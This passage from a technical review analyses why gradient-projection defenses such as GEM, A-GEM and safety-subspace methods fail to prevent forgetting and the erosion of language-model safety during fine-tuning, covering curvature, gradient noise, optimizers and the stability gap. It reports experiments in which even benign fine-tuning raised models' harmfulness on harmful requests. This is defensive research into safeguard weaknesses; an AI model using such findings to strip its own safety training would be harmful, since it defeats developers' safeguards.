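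A two-parameter example shows how this works. Let the safety loss be ½λy², which depends only on y, and let the fine-tuning loss be −x − xy. Training starts at the origin, where the fine-tuning gradient is (−1, 0), so at first it changes only x. But the slope of the fine-tuning loss along y is −x, so as x grows, training starts to increase y as well. For small t, x is about t, y is about t²/2, and the safety loss is about λt⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by about sixteen.

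The general proof of the fourth-power law has a gap. Its lower bound on the damage includes an unspecified error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t and can make the bound negative. The initial overlap ε also contributes a term proportional to t, which dominates the t² drift at the very start unless ε is zero. The law holds in the example, but the proof does not establish it for every model that meets the three conditions. The paper's experiments also do not measure how damage grows with training time.

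### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues tested whether safety depends on few directions. They computed gradients on 100 safe responses, compressed them to 4,096 dimensions by random projection, and found that the eigenvalues of F fell steeply in every layer. The sample size accounts for some of this, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. Only the steep decline among those 100 is evidence about the model.

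They then fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets, training either all the weights or low-rank adapters (LoRA). Another language model rated the responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Fine-tuning data | All weights, Qwen3-1.7B | All weights, LLaMA-3.2-3B | LoRA, Qwen3-1.7B | LoRA, LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
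| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School math | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Instructions selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Fine-tuning on school math increased Qwen3's harmfulness nearly as much as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but had little effect on LLaMA's. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, yet two of the LLaMA runs with LoRA finished with a harmfulness score of 1.10, slightly below the original model's.

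To link the damage to geometry, they calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from each model's compressed weight change. When they trained all the weights, the financial and medical advice produced about as much overlap as openly harmful answers, and the three benign datasets produced much less. The selected instructions were an exception, with high harmfulness but overlap not clearly higher than that of benign data.

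With LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that adapters introduce new dominant directions that the original F does not cover, or that the score misses second-order effects. This matters because many projection methods for language models operate on adapters.

Even where the score works, it cannot confirm the proposed mechanism, because it uses the total weight change. A run that moved into sensitive directions from the first step could score as high as one that moved there later because of curvature. Testing the mechanism would require measuring γ, and Springer and colleagues found that the necessary second-order calculations took too much computation.

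### Does the argument apply to projected updates?

Springer and colleagues present their theory as a reason why projection and other first-order defenses fail. However, their drift theorem follows training without projection, whose gradient merely happens to be orthogonal to the sensitive directions at the start. A method that projects every update behaves differently. With a fixed projection P and plain gradient descent, the total displacement after n steps is

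θₙ − θ₀ = −η Σₜ (I − P) gₜ

Since P(I − P) = 0, the displacement along the original sensitive directions is exactly zero after any number of steps, whatever the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. In the two-parameter example, a fixed projection keeps y at 0, and the safety loss never rises.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed projection of this kind, multiplying each weight update by a matrix that removes the directions active on a set of harmful prompts. The theory counts against such a method only if the sensitive directions rotate as the model changes, so that the fixed projection protects the wrong ones. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this by limiting their warning to projections that do not track the changing subspace.

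Rotation can make a fixed projection fail. If the safety loss in the example is instead ½λ(y − x²/2)², the sensitive direction at the origin is the same, but the flat valley now bends upward as x grows. (A model whose output is normally distributed with mean y − x²/2 and variance 1/λ has exactly this loss.) The table gives the leading term of the safety loss after a short time t.

| | Straight valley, ½λy² | Bent valley, ½λ(y − x²/2)² |
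|---|---|---|
| No projection | λt⁴/8 | λt⁸/128 |
| Fixed projection, y = 0 | 0 | λt⁴/8 |

In the bent valley, the fixed projection causes the fourth-power damage because it prevents the model from following the valley. A first-order test with a freshly computed gradient would detect this, since the safety loss slopes upward along x as soon as the model leaves the valley floor. Without the projection, training happens to curve the same way as the valley and does almost no damage, even though all three conditions hold at the origin.

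The paper's appendix on rotation does not settle the matter. It again considers only unprojected training, and it gives an upper limit on how fast the sensitive directions can rotate, which cannot show that they must rotate. The proof also subtracts the effect of rotation, ρ, from the drift, so it preserves the fourth-power law only if the curvature coupling γ is large enough relative to ρ. The stated condition is γ > ρ, but the printed inequality requires γ > 2ρ. The bent valley shows why some condition of this kind is necessary.

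### Evidence on rotation

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, found evidence of rotation. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples and repeatedly re-estimated the directions in its activations that lead to refusal. These directions moved steadily away from their original positions while the attack success rate rose. But the training was deliberately harmful and used no projection, and directions in activations are not the same as directions in the weights.

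Two other studies found more stability. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extracted a safety component using directions from the original model and added it to models that fine-tuning had made unsafe. For one Llama model, refusals on the AdvBench set of harmful requests rose from 4% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the safety subspace stays largely unchanged during fine-tuning, but they didn't measure the angles, so the successful repair is only indirect evidence.

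*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang et al., 2025) compared maps of the loss around a model before and after fine-tuning. The pattern of curvature differed by 1.46% for harmful text and 20.37% for general text. Each map covered only two directions and used 32 examples, so it could easily have missed rotation elsewhere.

There may also be no separate safety subspace to track. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* reports experiments on five open models in which the directions that strengthened safe behavior also strengthened unsafe behavior. Safety could still depend on a few sharp directions, but useful fine-tuning would need some of the same ones. The initial orthogonality condition would then be hard to meet, and projection would block useful learning.

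One way to deal with rotation is to update the projection. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code, recomputing the sensitive directions after each subject and merging them with the old ones. The model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 85.2. It fell to 43.6 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 67.4 with an older projection method that also recomputed its safety gradient for each subject. Guo and colleagues also penalized changes to the model's answers on safety examples and retrained it when refusals fell too far, so projection alone may not explain the difference. They monitored refusals because they expected indirect damage to accumulate despite the projection.

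### Using curvature to protect a loss

The simplest way to account for curvature is a line search, which measures the protected loss after a trial step and shortens the step if the loss has risen. This does not work immediately after projection, which can leave the protected loss with zero slope along the update. If the curvature is positive, every short step then raises the loss, and the search keeps shrinking the step toward zero. The update first needs a margin, meaning a negative slope in the protected loss, so that a short enough step lowers it.

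A method can also steer updates away from sharp directions without calculating the whole Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a million parameters. GPM chooses its protected directions from the inputs to each layer. Peng and colleagues add a similar constraint based on the gradients passed backward through the network. On 20 tasks drawn from CIFAR-100, GPM with a modern network and a regularizer lost 14.9 points of accuracy on old tasks, and adding the constraint reduced that drop to 0.35 points. Accuracy just after learning each task fell from 92.5% to 90.1%, but final accuracy rose from 77.6% to 89.8%.

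Bach and colleagues use curvature to repair safety after fine-tuning. Their protected loss is the loss on the fine-tuning task, and their goal is to make harmful text less likely. They look for the displacement that raises the loss on harmful text fastest for a given value of ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Hessian of the protected loss. The answer is proportional to

Δ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harm

where L_harm is the loss on harmful text. If the gradient of L_harm is equally large in two directions that are eigenvectors of H, with curvatures 100 and 1, the model moves 100 times farther in the flatter one. GEM takes account of slope and ignores curvature. This formula does the opposite, which makes sense only near a minimum of the protected loss.

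To make the calculation feasible, Bach and colleagues restrict it to adapter weights and estimate H⁻¹ from a limited history of gradients. They also replace the strict limit on ΔᵀHΔ with a scaled step, so the method they use in practice does not guarantee that the protected loss stays within its limit. This method reduced harmful responses to 3.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 8.1% and 3.4% for the best competing method. These results are from a single repair, and later fine-tuning could damage safety again.

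## Noisy batches and the optimizer between test and update

Short steps limit the damage from curvature only if the algorithm uses the true slope of the protected loss and moves the model in the direction it tested. In practice, it estimates the slope from a sample, and the optimizer often changes the direction after the test.

### The chance of a wrong verdict

Let h be the true gradient of the protected loss and u the proposed update direction, so that the step is safe to first order when ⟨u, h⟩ ≥ 0. The algorithm estimates h by averaging gradients over b reference examples, so its estimate of ⟨u, h⟩ has noise with standard deviation σ/√b, where σ is the standard deviation of the inner product across single examples. Noise in the new task's gradient causes no errors in this estimate, because the model moves along that noisy gradient.

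If the noise is roughly normal, the chance that the measured value has the wrong sign is

P(wrong sign) = Φ(−s), with s = |⟨u, h⟩| √b / σ

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the signal-to-noise ratio. The last column below assumes that a single example has a ratio of 0.1.

| Signal-to-noise ratio s | Chance of a wrong sign | Reference examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 1 |
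| 0.5 | 31% | 25 |
| 1 | 16% | 100 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 400 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 900 |

Errors are most common when h is small. The inner product shrinks with h, but σ usually doesn't, because the gradients of single examples can cancel out on average while each stays large. At a minimum of the old loss, which is roughly where training on a new task begins, s is zero and the test is as likely to accept a step as to reject it. Each such error does little harm because the inner product is small. The expected first-order increase in the old loss from wrongly accepting a harmful step never exceeds about 0.17 ησ/√b.

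### What a noisy projection leaves behind

Even when the verdict is right, the correction can be too small. A-GEM removes the component of g that lies along the measured gradient ĥ = h + e, so the corrected update g̃ is perpendicular to ĥ and not to h. Noise makes ĥ longer, and the projection formula divides by its squared length. If e is spread over many directions unrelated to g and h, the remaining slope is about

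⟨g̃, h⟩ ≈ ⟨g, h⟩ · ‖e‖² / (‖h‖² + ‖e‖²)

If the noise is as long as the true gradient, half of the conflict remains.

The earlier example had g = (2, 1) and an old gradient of (−1, 1), with inner product −1. Suppose we add a third parameter that affects neither loss on average, but whose entry in the measured old gradient is +√2 or −√2 with equal chance because of noise. The measured inner product is still −1, so the test always correctly detects the conflict. But the squared length of the measured gradient is 4 instead of 2, so A-GEM adds only a quarter of it to g instead of half. The first two entries of the update become (1.75, 1.25), and their inner product with the old gradient is −0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, the old loss still rises by 0.05. The increase is the same for both noise values, so the errors do not average out over many steps.

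### Noise in the update itself

The new task's mini-batch noise does harm through curvature. Suppose the optimizer moves the model by −η(u + ξ), where ξ is random noise with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The noise has no average effect on the first-order term, but it adds

½ η² tr(HΣ)

to the expected protected loss at every step. The trace adds up curvature times noise variance over all directions. Projection removes noise only along the few directions it tests, so most of this term survives. Using four times as many new-task examples per batch cuts it to a quarter.

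### An example over 10,000 steps

Suppose the learning rate is 0.001 and every proposed step has an inner product of −0.1 with the true protected gradient. Without projection, the old loss would rise by 1.0 over 10,000 steps. Suppose also that a fresh sample of 256 reference examples gives noise with the same norm as the true gradient and a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, and that tr(HΣ) is 10. The table leaves out the loss that curvature adds along the average step, which the previous section covered.

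| Reference examples per step | Harmful steps that pass | Rise from remaining conflict | Rise from update noise | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,587 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 228 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 1,024 | fewer than 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 4,096 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

With 256 examples, the 228 steps that pass by mistake add only about 0.02 to the total. Nearly all the damage comes from steps that the algorithm correctly flagged as harmful but corrected too little.

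### GEM's full memory and A-GEM's sample

GEM computes its reference gradients on its full memory at every update, so they have no sampling noise from one step to the next. The limited memory still introduces error, and because the stored examples never change, the model can keep drifting in a direction that looks safe when judged only on those examples. A-GEM has the same fixed error, and its random batches add new sampling noise at every step.

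The fresh error tends to grow with the number of tasks. In Guo and colleagues' settings for A-GEM-style methods, the memory holds 250 digits per task and the reference batch has 256 examples. The batch can cover the entire memory after one task, but it covers only about 6% of the 4,000 stored digits after sixteen tasks, or roughly 16 digits per task.

The length of the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so halving it takes four times the computation. Averaging reference gradients from recent steps takes less computation, but the older gradients were computed at earlier parameters. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes both errors in a bound on the old loss. An error in the reference gradient adds at most the error's length times the length of the update. A stale gradient adds at most the curvature times the distance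 moved since the last refresh times the length of the update.

### How momentum can carry a model uphill

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running sum, such as

mₜ = 0.9 mₜ₋₁ + gₜ

and moves the model by −ηmₜ. The test examines gₜ, but most of mₜ may come from gradients that passed at earlier points, where the protected loss sloped differently.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, x and y. The old loss is ½x², and the new-task gradient is (−1, −1) everywhere, so descending it raises both parameters. Training starts at x = −0.2 with a learning rate of 0.1 and no stored momentum. At first, raising x lowers both losses. Once x is positive, raising it further increases the old loss, so projection changes the gradient to (0, −1).

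| Step | Tested gradient, x entry | Momentum, x entry | x after the step | Old loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.005 |
| 2 | −1 | −1.9 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.71 | 0.26 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.54 | 0.41 | 0.086 |
| Much later | 0 | nearly 0 | 1.80 | 1.62 |

Every tested gradient passes the test, but the old loss ends at 81 times its starting value of 0.02. Plain SGD would stop at x = 0.1, where the old loss is 0.005.

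This cannot happen if the projection is fixed for the whole task and the optimizer starts each task with no stored momentum. All the gradients in the sum then lie in the same permitted subspace, so their sum does too. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating driving planners, and *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) both make this point. GEM's permitted region changes at every step, so GEM lacks this guarantee.

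### Adam, weight decay and clipping

Adam, a very common optimizer for neural networks, also rescales each parameter's step. AdamW, the version with separate weight decay, moves the model by

Δθ = −η m / (√v + ε) − ηλθ

Here m is a running average of gradients and v is a running average of their squares, and the division is done entry by entry. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and λ sets the strength of weight decay.

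Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) show with a simple example in *UP-MOPD* how an optimizer's rescaling can undo a passed test. Two losses have gradients (2, −1) and (0, 3), whose average is (1, 1). A step along −(1, 1) lowers both losses. If the optimizer shrinks the first entry to a tenth, the step becomes −(0.1, 1). Its inner product with the first gradient is +0.8, so it raises the first loss. In their training run, which combined medical and general skills in one language model, a test on the gradient and a test on AdamW's actual update disagreed at 10% of 1,391 steps. The gradient passed and the update failed at 1.65% of steps. At 8.3%, the gradient failed and the update passed, so a gradient test would have intervened unnecessarily.

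Rescaling does more damage when the method protects a whole subspace. In *ContinualDrive*, the projected gradient had almost no component in the protected subspace, but under AdamW, 10.4% of the update to one set of adapter weights lay there. With SGD, the update stayed outside that subspace up to rounding error.

*Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem for methods that only partly remove a protected component. If projection halves the gradient in some direction, √v eventually halves there too, and Adam restores the step to its original size when it divides by √v. Hu, Yu and colleagues predicted that removing a share α would inflate the effective learning rate by 1/(1 − α), and their measurements for eight values of α came within 8% of this. Calculating v from the unprojected gradient reduced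 forgetting from 11.0 to 9.1 on their scale, compared with 12.6 without protection. But on a harder sequence of tasks that relied on many of the same directions, the same fix with a constant α led to more forgetting than no protection (14.1 against 13.2).

Weight decay shrinks every parameter, including those that old tasks need, and no test on the gradient detects it. With Zhu and colleagues' learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and decay of 0.1, the weights shrink by only about 0.014% over 1,410 steps. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the same decay would shrink them by about 26% over 10,000 steps if nothing counteracted it.

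Gradient clipping limits the size of a gradient. Scaling down the whole vector keeps its direction but gives the current gradient less weight relative to stored momentum. Clipping each entry separately can change whether the gradient passes the test. For example, the vector (3, 1) is perpendicular to a protected gradient of (1, −3), but capping its entries at 1 gives (1, 1), which has an inner product of −2 with that gradient.

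Theory and practice often differ here. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026), for instance, analyzes a chosen vector as if it were the parameter step, but passes it to AdamW in the experiments. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* notes that earlier projection methods reported results only with plain SGD. In its reinforcement learning experiments, the model forgot old tasks when Adam received projected gradients, so the method projects Adam's output instead.

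### Testing the final update

The direct remedy is to let the optimizer compute its full step, test that step against the protected gradients, and project it if it fails. Zhu and colleagues do this, then test again after rounding the new parameters to storage precision. If two repair attempts fail, they leave the parameters unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues' method adds little time to training that already calculates protected gradients. Its average step took 94.8 seconds, compared with 92.9 for projecting the gradient before AdamW and 66.6 without projection. It averaged 60.0 over eight benchmarks, against 59.0 for gradient projection and 59.1 for no projection. At the checkpoint tested for significance, none of the eight differences from the unprotected model was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The method guarantees only that, to first order, losses on the current batch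 do not rise. Measuring the loss after each step would also catch increases caused by curvature, but over thousands of steps, noise in the measurements would let some bad steps through.

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) compared the options in a small experiment in *Towards Continual Learning*. They trained a 500-million-parameter language model for 60 Adam steps on eight examples while protecting 99% of the main directions in its weight matrices.

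| Where the projection acts | Weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98% | 13.0 |
| Gradient only | 69% | 0.72 |
| Gradient and final update | 0% | 3.28 |
| Final update only | 0% | 0.13 |

Projecting both the gradient and the update also kept the update out of the protected directions, but it did far more damage than projecting the update alone. This is probably because Adam enlarges the small gradient left after the first projection, so the model moves too far in the permitted directions. Some of the benefit of projecting only the final update may therefore come from taking smaller steps. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026), which also projects after Adam, controls for this with a run that uses the same step lengths but unprojected directions.

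Another option is to change the optimizer so that its updates stay in the permitted subspace. *Subspace Networks* (2025) does this to reduce communication in distributed training, by giving all the weights in each row the same scaling factor. The same change should work for GPM, whose projection acts within each row.

Ma and colleagues found that projecting the gradient before AdamW preserved old behavior better than projecting the final update, the opposite of what the argument for testing the final update predicts. They taught Mistral-7B to label sentiment with codes and used 48 reference examples to protect its earlier answers. With a single average constraint, projecting each gradient kept 98% of the old answers on 23 test prompts. Projecting the final update kept 7%, about the same as without protection, even though every update passed. On 120 other prompts, the figures were 55% and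 4%. Using separate constraints for four categories of old behavior raised the results for final updates to 71% on the 23 prompts and 24% on the 120, still below those for projecting the gradient with the same constraints.

The small size of the correction may explain this. For 645 updates that failed their test, Zhu and colleagues calculated that projection would have changed the typical update by less than 2% of its length. Such a correction satisfies the constraint but leaves the new task's update almost unchanged. Correcting the gradient before Adam processes it adds some of the old task's gradient to Adam's running averages, where it also influences later steps, much as continued training on old examples would. Ma and colleagues' experiment cannot isolate this effect, because changing where the projection acts also changes everything the optimizer stores afterward.

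## What per-update testing of old tasks shows

GEM checks every update, but Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested old tasks only when a new task ended. If accuracy on an old task were 95% when new training began, fell to 40% within ten updates and climbed back to 93% by the end, an end-of-task test would show a drop of only two percentage points. But the protected loss would almost certainly have risen while accuracy was falling, which the chain of inequalities rules out.

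### Two measures of the worst moment

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested old tasks after every update. With replay, GEM and several other methods, they found that accuracy on old tasks fell sharply when a new task began, then recovered partly or fully, a pattern they call the stability gap.

Their main measure is average minimum accuracy, or min-ACC. Let Aᵢ(n) be the accuracy on task i after update n, and let nᵢ be the update at which training on task i ended. While the model learns task k,

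min-ACC = (1/(k − 1)) Σᵢ minₙ Aᵢ(n), over old tasks i < k and updates n > nᵢ

Each old task contributes its worst moment since the model learned it, even if those moments came at different times.

Windowed forgetting measures sudden drops in accuracy. It is the largest fall from one test to a later one within any w consecutive tests of the run, averaged over tasks. If four tests in a row on a task give 95%, 60%, 80% and 93%, the minimum is 60% and the windowed forgetting is 35 points. A slow decline over thousands of updates can also lower min-ACC, but it hardly affects windowed forgetting over ten updates.

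### The gap under replay

De Lange and colleagues first tested experience replay, which stores some old examples and mixes them into every training batch. On Split-MiniImagenet, a sequence of 20 tasks with five classes of photographs each, replay finished with an average accuracy of 32.9%. Its min-ACC was 0.5%, so the network almost completely forgot nearly every old task at one point or another during training.

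They also varied how often they tested. The table gives min-ACC in percent for replay on three benchmarks. Split-MNIST has five tasks of two digits each, and Mini-DomainNet moves between image styles, such as paintings and sketches.

| Updates between tests | Split-MNIST | Split-MiniImagenet | Mini-DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0 | 0.5 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 77.4 | 1.4 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 91.3 | 3.1 | 15.8 |
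| 1,000 | 91.3 | 3.6 | 16.5 |

Testing every 100 updates missed most of the damage on Split-MNIST, but even the sparsest schedule caught most of it on Split-MiniImagenet. Whether sparse testing catches a drop can also depend on chance. On a fourth benchmark, Split-CIFAR10, tests every 100 updates missed one task's fall to zero accuracy in two of five runs.

In a separate experiment, the network learned three versions of the digit data, each rotated further than the one before. As the rotation between tasks grew from 10 to 80 degrees, final accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but min-ACC fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. A developer who looked only at final accuracy would have greatly underestimated the effect of larger rotations.

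De Lange and colleagues explain replay's gap by splitting the training gradient into a new-task part and an old-task part. When a new task begins, the network is close to a minimum of the old loss, so the old-task part is nearly zero and the first updates follow the new task alone. Those updates worsen performance on the old task, which makes the old-task part grow, and the network then relearns what it lost. Their measurements on Split-MNIST fit this explanation. The gap persisted even when the replay memory held every earlier example.

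### GEM's larger gap

On Split-MNIST, GEM's stability gap was considerably larger than replay's. On Split-CIFAR10, GEM's accuracy on old tasks dropped almost to zero at each switch, recovered briefly and then declined again. GEM had seemed likely to do better because its test depends on the angle between two gradients and not on their length, so even a tiny old-task gradient can block an update.

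For GEM, De Lange and colleagues treated the correction that the projection adds to the new gradient, g̃ − g, as the old-task part. Right after a task switch, this correction was large, whereas replay's old-task gradient was close to zero. GEM was therefore detecting strong conflicts and correcting the updates, yet old-task accuracy still fell further than under replay. At the switches to the third and fourth tasks, the correction also shrank almost to zero for a few updates, so the new task's gradient determined those updates almost entirely. This might explain part of the drop, but De Lange and colleagues concluded that their account left open questions for methods like GEM.

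### Adding projection to replay

In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven suggested that projection might work better if the network trained on old and new data together, instead of using the old data only as a constraint. They preregistered the experiments, publishing the hypotheses and methods before they had results.

They trained networks with replay from a limited memory and with full joint training, which keeps all the old data. They ran each version without projection, with GEM's projection and with A-GEM's. The table shows min-ACC in percent for networks that trained on each task's data several times. In Domain CIFAR-100, the network sorts photographs into 20 broad categories, and each task uses different members of those categories.

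| Training | Rotated MNIST | Domain CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 83.1 | 33.2 |
| Replay with GEM | 84.1 | 7.2 |
| Replay with A-GEM | 82.5 | 34.0 |
| Joint training | 86.7 | 42.9 |
| Joint training with GEM | 87.5 | 42.2 |
| Joint training with A-GEM | 86.6 | 42.7 |

GEM's one-point gain on Rotated MNIST is small relative to standard errors of about half a point, although final accuracy clearly improved, from 91.9% to 93.7%. On Domain CIFAR-100, adding GEM to replay reduced final accuracy from 48.6% to 23.9%. A-GEM had no clear effect on any of the four benchmarks.

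One reason for A-GEM's lack of effect is that it seldom had anything to correct. In the runs on Domain CIFAR-100 that passed over the data only once, A-GEM did not change a single replay update, though those runs also had no clear stability gap. The formula for the replay gradient shows why conflicts are rare. While the network learns task t, Hess and colleagues train on

g_joint = (1/t) g_new + (1 − 1/t) g_old

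and use the same g_old for A-GEM's test. The inner product of g_joint with g_old is negative only if

−⟨g_new, g_old⟩ > (t − 1) ‖g_old‖²

On the fifth task, replay fails the first-order test only if the new gradient opposes the old one by more than four times the old gradient's squared length. Replay therefore passes the test in most cases, yet the gap still appears. This is evidence against relying on the test, whichever method enforces it.

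### Which explanation fits GEM?

The full results for Rotated MNIST include GEM and A-GEM without replay at three learning rates. Each run used 2,000 updates per task. The table again shows min-ACC.

| Learning rate | No protection | A-GEM | GEM | Replay with GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.9 | 33.0 | 43.6 | 84.1 |
| 0.01 | 30.2 | 39.5 | 55.9 | 84.4 |
| 0.001 | 31.2 | 47.7 | 84.6 | 86.5 |

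Shorter steps nearly doubled GEM's min-ACC, while its final accuracy stayed between 90.8% and 92.4%. This is what the theory of finite steps predicts. The unprotected network still forgot most of the old tasks at the same learning rate, so the small rate did not help GEM merely by keeping the network near its starting point. At a learning rate of 0.001, GEM was about as stable as replay without projection, which reached 84.9%.

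Shorter steps helped A-GEM much less than GEM. During the second task there is only one old task to protect, so both methods impose the same constraint. But GEM also has memory strength, a constant that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato added to its projection, and Hess and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the methods to it. Memory strength can give the old loss a margin that A-GEM's projection lacks, which also helps explain how GEM recovers at all.

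When Hess and colleagues varied the memory strength for replay with GEM, larger values reduced the gap on Rotated MNIST but made the network collapse earlier on Domain CIFAR-100. They no longer saw a collapse at values below 0.05, a tenth of the usual 0.5. The fall from 33.2% to 7.2% is therefore evidence against that setting of GEM, but it provides little evidence about the constraint itself.

Plain GEM did badly on Domain CIFAR-100 at every learning rate tested, so short steps alone do not fix it. Its min-ACC was between 3.5% and 5.1%, around the 5% expected from guessing and below the unprotected network's 11.6% to 16.9%. Memory strength may be a cause here too, and so may batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals using statistics from each batch. Common versions of GEM compute each old task's gradient with different statistics from those used in training. Hess and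 colleagues froze the statistics to limit this mismatch, but they did not test how much the mismatch mattered.

The choice of objective had the largest effect when steps were large. At a learning rate of 0.1, training on old and new digits together (replay) reached a min-ACC of 83.1%, compared with 43.6% for GEM, and adding projection to replay raised it by one more point. At 0.001, replay had almost no advantage. This may be because replay lowers the old loss again after a step raises it, which matters less when each step raises it only slightly.

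Vanishing gradients explain replay's gap better than GEM's. They account for the first update or two, but De Lange and colleagues found large corrections soon afterward. Gradient noise does not look like the main cause either. With one pass over Rotated MNIST at a learning rate of 0.01, GEM's min-ACC was 79.5% with batches of 10 and 61.8% with batches of 128, even though smaller batches give noisier gradients and require about thirteen times as many updates. Small batches may have left the loss on old tasks flatter, but nobody measured its curvature in these runs.

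Momentum remains a likely cause, because both teams applied it after the projection. Lowering the learning rate reduces the harm from both momentum and curvature, so the results above cannot be used to separate their effects.

### What accuracy reveals about the loss

GEM constrains the loss on stored examples, but these experiments report accuracy on test images. Accuracy can fall even when the loss improves. Suppose a classifier with two possible answers gives the correct one a probability of 0.55 on each of two examples. It gets both right, with an average loss of 0.60. If the probabilities change to 0.90 and 0.45, the average loss falls to 0.45 while accuracy falls to 50%.

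Large drops in accuracy are less ambiguous. A classifier that picks the wrong answer gives the correct one a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that example is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. GEM's min-ACC of 43.6% therefore implies an average test loss of at least 0.39 at the worst moments. A well-trained digit classifier typically has a loss of around 0.1, so the loss on test images must have risen substantially.

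The loss on the stored examples probably rose too. De Lange and colleagues measured min-ACC under replay on both training and test images of Split-MNIST and found almost the same values, 72.6% and 73.0%. But they did not repeat the comparison for GEM, and neither team reported the constrained loss before and after each update.

Separating the explanations would require measuring, at every update, the slope of the loss on stored examples along the step actually taken, the change in that loss, and the change in loss on held-out examples.

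- If the slope is negative but the stored loss rises, curvature is responsible.
- If the projected gradient passes but the actual step has a positive slope, the optimizer is responsible.
- If the stored loss stays level while the held-out loss rises, the stored examples represent the task poorly.

### Later studies

The more recent *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) reports some of these measurements, though without projection. It compares optimizers on networks trained on all tasks so far. On Split MNIST, min-ACC was 95.9% with plain SGD and 72.5% with momentum. Plain SGD also did better on Split CIFAR-10 (68.7% against 52.8%) but slightly worse on Domain CIFAR-100 (about 49% against 51%). Momentum clearly contributes to the stability gap in some settings, but removing it does not eliminate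 the gap.

Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues also tracked the first task's loss and curvature around the first switch on Split MNIST. Curvature rose with every optimizer, so a step that was safe when the new task began may be too long a few updates later. Momentum and Adam produced much larger spikes in the loss than plain SGD did. In another test, they raised the learning rate whenever the network became uncertain, as it does when new classes appear. This variant had the largest average gap of those they compared, which is further evidence that long steps at a switch are dangerous.

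Lee and Storkey (2023), in *Chunking*, found the stability gap even when the task stayed the same. They divided ordinary image datasets into chunks with the same mix of classes and trained a network on one chunk at a time. The network reached 100% accuracy on each chunk, then quickly forgot much of what was specific to it. Routine updates on more data of the same kind can therefore cause temporary regressions.

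In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) trained four algorithms on simple balancing tasks. The tasks had the same physics and rewards, but each rotated the sensor readings differently. All four algorithms' performance on earlier tasks dropped sharply after at least one switch, even though they could still practice those tasks. Keeping the optimizer's stored state across the switch did not prevent the drops.

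Pusch and colleagues then tested policies along straight lines between the parameters before and after each new task. For two of the algorithms, performance on the first task stayed high along the whole line, so a safe path existed, but training followed a different one. For the other two, the straight line also passed through poor policies, so any safe path would have had to curve.

Evidence on language models is thinner. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) reports that models trained further on medical text first got worse at medical tasks and then improved. General abilities followed the same pattern when the new text was general. This initial drop suggests that a falling training loss may not mean better performance, even on the task a developer is trying to improve.

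Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, came closest to making the measurements that the GEM experiments lack. They taught three small language models to judge sentiment and then to classify news, using 128 updates without protection against forgetting for the second task. They split the old task's loss into confusion, which measures how poorly the model distinguishes among the old answers, and leakage, which measures how much probability it gives to words outside that set. Leakage rose in all 18 runs, while confusion fell in 16.

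In two runs, leakage rose by less than confusion fell, so the total loss on the old task decreased. But the model chose the correct word less often, because words outside the old answer set had become more likely. Both runs would have satisfied a constraint on the total loss that was checked only at the end.

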